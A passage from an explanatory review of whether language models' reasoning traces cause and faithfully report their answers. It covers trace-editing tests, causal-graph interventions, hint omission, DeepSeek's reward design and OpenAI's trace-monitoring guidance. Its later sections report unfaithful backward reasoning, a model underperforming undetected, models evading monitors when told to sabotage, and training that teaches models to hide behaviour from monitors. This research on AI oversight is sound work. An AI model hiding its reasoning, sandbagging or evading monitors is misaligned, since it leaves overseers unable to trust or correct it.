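Some of the nine models were distilled and others were trained with reinforcement learning, but they also differ in size and origin, so the results don't show which training makes a model robust. The closest comparison comes from a separate test, in which models had to find the first error in a trace. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B beat the ordinary version 50.8% to 2.8% on sorting words and 38.1% to 15.2% on matching brackets. On arithmetic and on tracking objects, the two were within one percentage point.

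### Ignoring an error or correcting it

Suppose a model is simplifying 16/64 and an experimenter inserts the line "16 goes into 64 five times". If the model still answers 1/4, it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, or the line may have had no effect because the model already had its answer. The trace matters a great deal in the first case and may not matter in the second, but a robustness score counts both as successes. The score in *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) does this too, since it is close to 1 if a model keeps its accuracy after errors such as a wrong calculation or a skipped step.

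What the model writes next can help to show whether it corrected the inserted text or ignored it. In one of von Recum and colleagues' problems, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times that number. When they inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, the model replied that this wasn't quite right and returned to the correct equation. When they inserted a passage about slavery and the American Civil War, it remarked that its problem was about a two-digit number and went on. The first response looks like a correction, while the second passage gave the model nothing to correct, so ignoring it was sensible.

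The models expressed doubt more often after every edit except paraphrasing. The share of sentences expressing doubt jumped from its usual 15%, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrased traces contained less doubt than usual, and the models continued in the same confident style, wrote less and made more mistakes. This doesn't establish that doubt produces the recovery, because the paraphrases changed the style of everything written so far, and something else about them could have caused the harm.

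A more direct test added the word "Wait" after each edit in the logic problems. When the edit inserted the start of an unrelated trace early on, this raised robustness by 20.5 percentage points. The gain after a wrong step was less than one point at every position, but many models had little room to improve because they were already close to the maximum score. So the word can bring a model back to its problem, but the models could recover from a single wrong step without it.

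Results are more mixed for errors that models make themselves. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained ones. On some benchmarks, the reasoning models recovered from their own failures two to three times as often. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the ordinary models recovered more often and were more accurate overall. In traces without a detected failure, both kinds of model reached the right answer 96% to 99% of the time.

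A stricter experiment would make the model answer immediately after the edit, so that it couldn't write a correction. An unchanged answer would then show that the model didn't need that part of the trace, although it may still have noticed the mistake.

### A causal graph of the answer

Fu and colleagues' main experiment works roughly like this. They treat the instruction Z, the written solution X and the answer Y as variables in a causal graph. The instruction includes the problem. Two of the possible graphs represent the main dispute about traces:

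- Z → X → Y. The problem leads to the solution, and the solution leads to the answer.
- X ← Z → Y. The problem leads to the answer directly and separately leads to the solution, which is then a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway.

A reader can't tell the two graphs apart, because both can produce the same sensible trace followed by 1/4. This is Pearl's distinction between association and intervention, applied to the trace. The researchers therefore intervene on X by replacing the solution with random reasoning while keeping the instruction unchanged. The answer should get worse under the first graph but stay the same under the second, which has no arrow from X to Y.

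They also test the direct arrow from Z to Y. They keep the solution and add a remark such as "I think the answer is 1/5" to the instruction. If the model takes its answer from the solution, the remark should not change it. The graph has both arrows into Y if both changes affect the answer, and no arrows into Y if neither does.

Reasoning models first write a long exploratory text, T, and then a shorter solution, so their graph has four variables. The table shows accuracy in multiplying three-digit numbers.

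| What the researchers changed | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 99.0% |
| Exploratory text replaced | – | 98.8% |
| Written solution replaced | 4.0% | 65.2% |
| Wrong answer suggested | 84.8% | 98.2% |

Both models fit the first graph here. GPT-4 depended almost completely on its written solution, while R1 still got about two thirds of the answers right without a usable one. Replacing R1's exploratory text had almost no effect, but the text may still be useful, because the experiment kept the solution unchanged and so removed the most likely way for the exploratory text to influence the answer.

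On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 94.6% normally and 93.2% with a random solution, and the wrong suggestion didn't affect it. Fu and colleagues compare this pattern to memorizing answers. A model that can solve easy problems internally would behave the same way, so the experiment can't distinguish memorization from hidden computation.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

R1 and QwQ-32B fitted the first graph on five of six tasks, and three models distilled from R1 fitted it on three of six. Fu and colleagues say QwQ was trained almost entirely with answer rewards and R1 with a mixture that includes them. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes reasoning more causal and that distillation doesn't.

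The difference is two tasks per model, and the classification depends on significance tests run on different numbers of problems. R1 got an extra arrow for a relative loss of 1.8% on 500 addition problems, while GPT-4 didn't get one for a loss of 7.1% on 204 logic problems.

The researchers' own training runs are better evidence because they tested the same model before and after training. They used GRPO with answer rewards on mathematics problems. The table shows the relative losses averaged over six tasks.

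| Starting model | Loss when the solution is random | Loss when someone suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base version | 41% → 65% | 56% → 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-trained | 61% → 59% | 7.5% → 5.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the base model's answers depend much more on what it wrote. The instruction-trained model's answers already depended on its solutions, and this barely changed. But that model went from fitting the first graph on one task to fitting it on four, because wrong suggestions lost their effect on three tasks. On addition, the loss from wrong suggestions rose from 7% to 20% after training. So answer rewards can strengthen the link between trace and answer even though the reward doesn't measure that link, and the size of the effect depends on the starting model.

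Distillation produced no similar gain. A distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was more accurate than the instruction-trained version of the same base model (84% compared with 76%), but each model fitted the first graph on three tasks. As with models trained on corrupted traces, answers improved without becoming more closely linked to the written steps.

### When the trace leaves something out

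A trace can cause the answer and still omit a reason for it. Suppose a remark in the prompt suggests 1/5 as the answer for 16/64, and the model writes a solution that leads to 1/5 without mentioning the remark. Replacing the solution would change the answer, so the trace would pass Fu and colleagues' first test. It could also pass the second, which keeps the solution fixed, because the remark influenced the answer by shaping the solution.

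Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models hints, some of them wrong, and selected the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reinforcement learning with answer rewards made Claude's traces more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off when the model was mentioning 28% of the hints on one set of questions and 20% on another.

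The two studies are more consistent than their main results suggest. Answer rewards can make a model use its trace more, because the trace helps it reach correct answers, but they don't reward the model for mentioning everything that influenced the trace.

### Measuring the computation inside

Even these tests only compare a model's inputs with its outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a second network that imitates the model but has parts that are easier to interpret. They traced which parts contributed to an answer, then suppressed or activated matching parts of the original model to check the result.

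One prompt asked for 36 + 59. The model used two parallel paths to reach 95. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is valid, but it differs from the computation the researchers found inside the model. Because the model gave this explanation after its answer, the case shows that it can describe its own computation wrongly, but doesn't show that traces written before an answer have no effect on it.

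In another case, the model's written steps matched its internal computation. The model had to multiply 5 by the square root of 0.64 and round down. It wrote that the root is 0.8 and the product 4, and the researchers found parts of the network that computed the root and passed the result to the next step. In another version, the problem used the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't calculate, and the prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from that answer, choosing 0.8 as the cosine because 5 times 0.8 is 4, and presented this as an ordinary calculation.

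The same model wrote a faithful trace for one problem and an unfaithful one for a very similar problem. An overall verdict on the model's faithfulness or an average over many tasks would hide this difference. The internal method is still hard to apply widely, and the researchers say it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also studied one finished model, so these cases can't show whether step rewards, answer rewards or distillation would have made the backward calculation less likely.

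## What developers of large models report

Developers of the largest models disclose very different amounts about how they trained them. DeepSeek has published formulas for some of its rewards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra mentions improvements to grading during reinforcement learning, but not whether OpenAI rewards answers, steps or both. Developers rarely publish a second version of a large model that differs only in its reward, so their reports can show that a method worked, but usually not that it worked better than the alternative.

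### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its reasoning model R1 and an experimental predecessor, R1-Zero. R1-Zero learned through GRPO with two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Puduppully and colleagues point out that neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning trace. They add that Kimi k1.5, another Chinese model from the same month, also learned mainly from whether its traces led to correct answers.

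DeepSeek trained R1 partly with rewards that depended on its reasoning traces. R1-Zero's traces mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping R1's traces in one language, which slightly lowered its performance. For general requests, DeepSeek also graded the whole response, including the trace, for harmful content.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

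- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Models label steps unreliably, and human labelling is too slow at a large scale.
- Models learn to exploit a trained scorer, and retraining the scorer takes computing power and complicates the whole process.

Controlled experiments support the second and third reasons. Scorers miss many errors in difficult solutions, and training on their scores has collapsed. The first reason matters less for a school arithmetic solution with one calculation per line than for a trace in which the model tries an idea, drops it and returns to it pages later.

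DeepSeek still considered these scorers useful for choosing among finished responses. It published no results from the failed attempts and warned that these failures didn't prove the approach unworkable. R1's success shows that a model can become very good at mathematics without step rewards, but it leaves open whether better step rewards would have helped.

### A grader for whole proofs

Ten months later, DeepSeek was grading reasoning again. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that they did this because a correct answer can come from flawed logic and many proof problems have no short answer to check. They report that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as correct.

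They first trained a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists any errors and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs for comparison. If the mathematician's score was *s* and the verifier's was *s′*, the verifier earned

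1 − |s′ − s|

provided its response had the right format.

If a proof omits one minor case and a mathematician scores it 0.5, a verifier that also scores it 0.5 could earn the full reward even if it based that score on an algebra mistake that doesn't exist. Outcome rewards have the same weakness because they can reward a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second grading model, the meta-verifier, on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It rates each analysis by checking whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward is multiplied by this rating, so it gets no reward for the invented algebra mistake if the rating is 0. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier's ratings were used both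 to reward the verifier and to measure its improvement, so part of the rise may only show that the verifier had learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

### A reward for admitting mistakes

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. They had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and judge it in the same response tended to call it correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded both the proof and the model's assessment of it. For a response in the right format, the reward is

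R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the score the model gives itself, and *m* is a rating of the quality of its self-assessment. The table shows the highest reward possible for different combinations of *s* and *s′*, with *m* set to 1.

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
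| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model gets some reward for admitting that its proof has failed, but none for claiming that the failed proof is correct. It gets far more for repairing the proof, so it benefits from finding its own mistakes before it finishes.

The verifier examines the steps but gives the proof a single score, so the reward doesn't show which step failed. This score resembles the stricter labels in Lightman and colleagues' experiment, which counted a solution as correct only if every step passed. If the method works, that is evidence that judging the reasoning helps, but not that rewarding each step separately does.

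As the model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by having the verifier analyse each new proof many times. The proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a genuine error. This method replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The verifier could still miss the same kind of error every time, in which case the flawed proof would get a 1 and retraining would teach the verifier to keep accepting it.

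### What the competition results show

Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. Because mathematicians checked the reasoning, these scores are much better evidence of valid proofs than a count of correct answers.

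These results came from a search that began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. In single attempts at 91 easier problems, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the team's own verifier judged the proofs, and the model had been trained to score well on it. Shao and colleagues also didn't report results for a matching model trained only on final answers. The results show that a model trained with a proof grader can write excellent proofs, but not how much of its success is due to the grader rather than the search or the underlying model.

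### Proofs that a program can check

A proof assistant such as Lean can check proofs in place of the verifier. The model writes its proof in Lean's formal language and receives a reward if Lean accepts it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from formally checked proofs. Together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from April 2025, also learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs. DeepSeek split difficult theorems into lemmas, smaller results that the proof could build on. Early in training, it penalized proofs that left out the planned lemmas. The model therefore received temporary guidance about a proof's structure as well as a reward for the finished proof.

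Lean could also supply rewards for individual steps, because it reports where a proof fails. But as with other step rewards, a model could collect them by writing valid lines that don't help prove the theorem.

Lean can't check whether the formal theorem matches the intended question, and it doesn't check any informal working the model wrote first.

### Submitted proofs and private working

A proof has to convince its reader but doesn't have to show how its author found it. Developers, however, read a trace to learn what the model is doing, including whether it is cheating on a task or ignoring a restriction, so a trace that openly describes bad behaviour is useful to them.

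Grading a model's reasoning trace may improve the reasoning or only its appearance. For example, a model may write a valid division for 16/64 but not use it to reach its answer. More generally, training a model against a monitor that reads its trace can teach it to hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

Developers can avoid part of the conflict by grading only the submitted work. The reward in *DeepSeekMath-V2* scores the proof and the self-assessment, but not any private reasoning that comes before them. Developers can therefore grade the proof as strictly as they like without directly rewarding private reasoning for looking good.

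The separation may be incomplete, because the same network writes both texts and habits it learns in one could spread to the other. The separation also helps less when the result is hard to check. A mathematician can judge a finished proof without seeing the working behind it, but after an agent has spent hours changing software, the result may look fine even though the trace reveals a problem.

### How OpenAI's advice changed

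OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented step rewards as a safety measure, as Ought had done the year before. It argued that step rewards train a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome rewards may reinforce a process nobody would approve. OpenAI said this method improved performance, at least in mathematics, although safety methods often make a model less capable. The evidence came from Lightman and colleagues' experiments on choosing among finished solutions.

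OpenAI gave nearly the opposite advice on traces in guidelines for reinforcement learning that it published on September 29, 2026. The guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. They also recommend live monitoring for harmful actions. Developers can still read the trace as long as their reading doesn't affect the reward.

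The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The 2023 experiments used short mathematics solutions that resemble submitted proofs, while the 2026 guidelines mainly concern agents whose private reasoning helps people supervise them. But the earlier claim that endorsed reasoning is safer no longer looks reliable, because a model's endorsed reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

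OpenAI describes the guidelines as best practices that it expects to revise. They don't show how consistently OpenAI has followed the guidelines in its training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company evaluates how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before release.

### Harder traces to monitor in GPT-6 Astra

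When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that Astra's traces were harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information. Astra could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the model's system card, the safety document published with it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

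OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how often a model changes its trace in a particular way when instructed to. An instruction might forbid a certain word, for example. High controllability is a warning sign, because a model that can shape its trace at will could also leave things out. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

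| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The finding is unwelcome for OpenAI, so it is more credible than a favourable claim would be. But most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also reports that Astra violated safety restrictions less often overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. However, if some of those flags depended on the trace, a less informative trace could also have lowered the count.

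Answer rewards alone probably don't explain the change. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March 2026 study in which training with verifiable rewards reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. Most models in the study followed such instructions less than 10% of the time. Something else must have outweighed that effect in Astra, or the effect doesn't hold for newer models.

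Astra's architecture is one candidate. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which can run text through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token. Looping could therefore let a model do more computation without writing it out as text. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* also suggests that looping may make reasoning less transparent. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra's own traces than about other companies taking the technique further.

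OpenAI later examined its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, OpenAI linked the loss of transparency to greater capability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A smaller model with a long reasoning trace can sometimes match a stronger one with a short trace and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. In some tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors, so controllability is only an indirect measure of the risk.

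The trend continued in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI found evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Later that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree to limit their models' capability until researchers reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to trace monitors (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026).

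Several things changed between these models at once, so outsiders can't work out how much the rewards contributed. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, may be able to learn more. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, versions saved during training and relevant training data. One claim they will test is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence.
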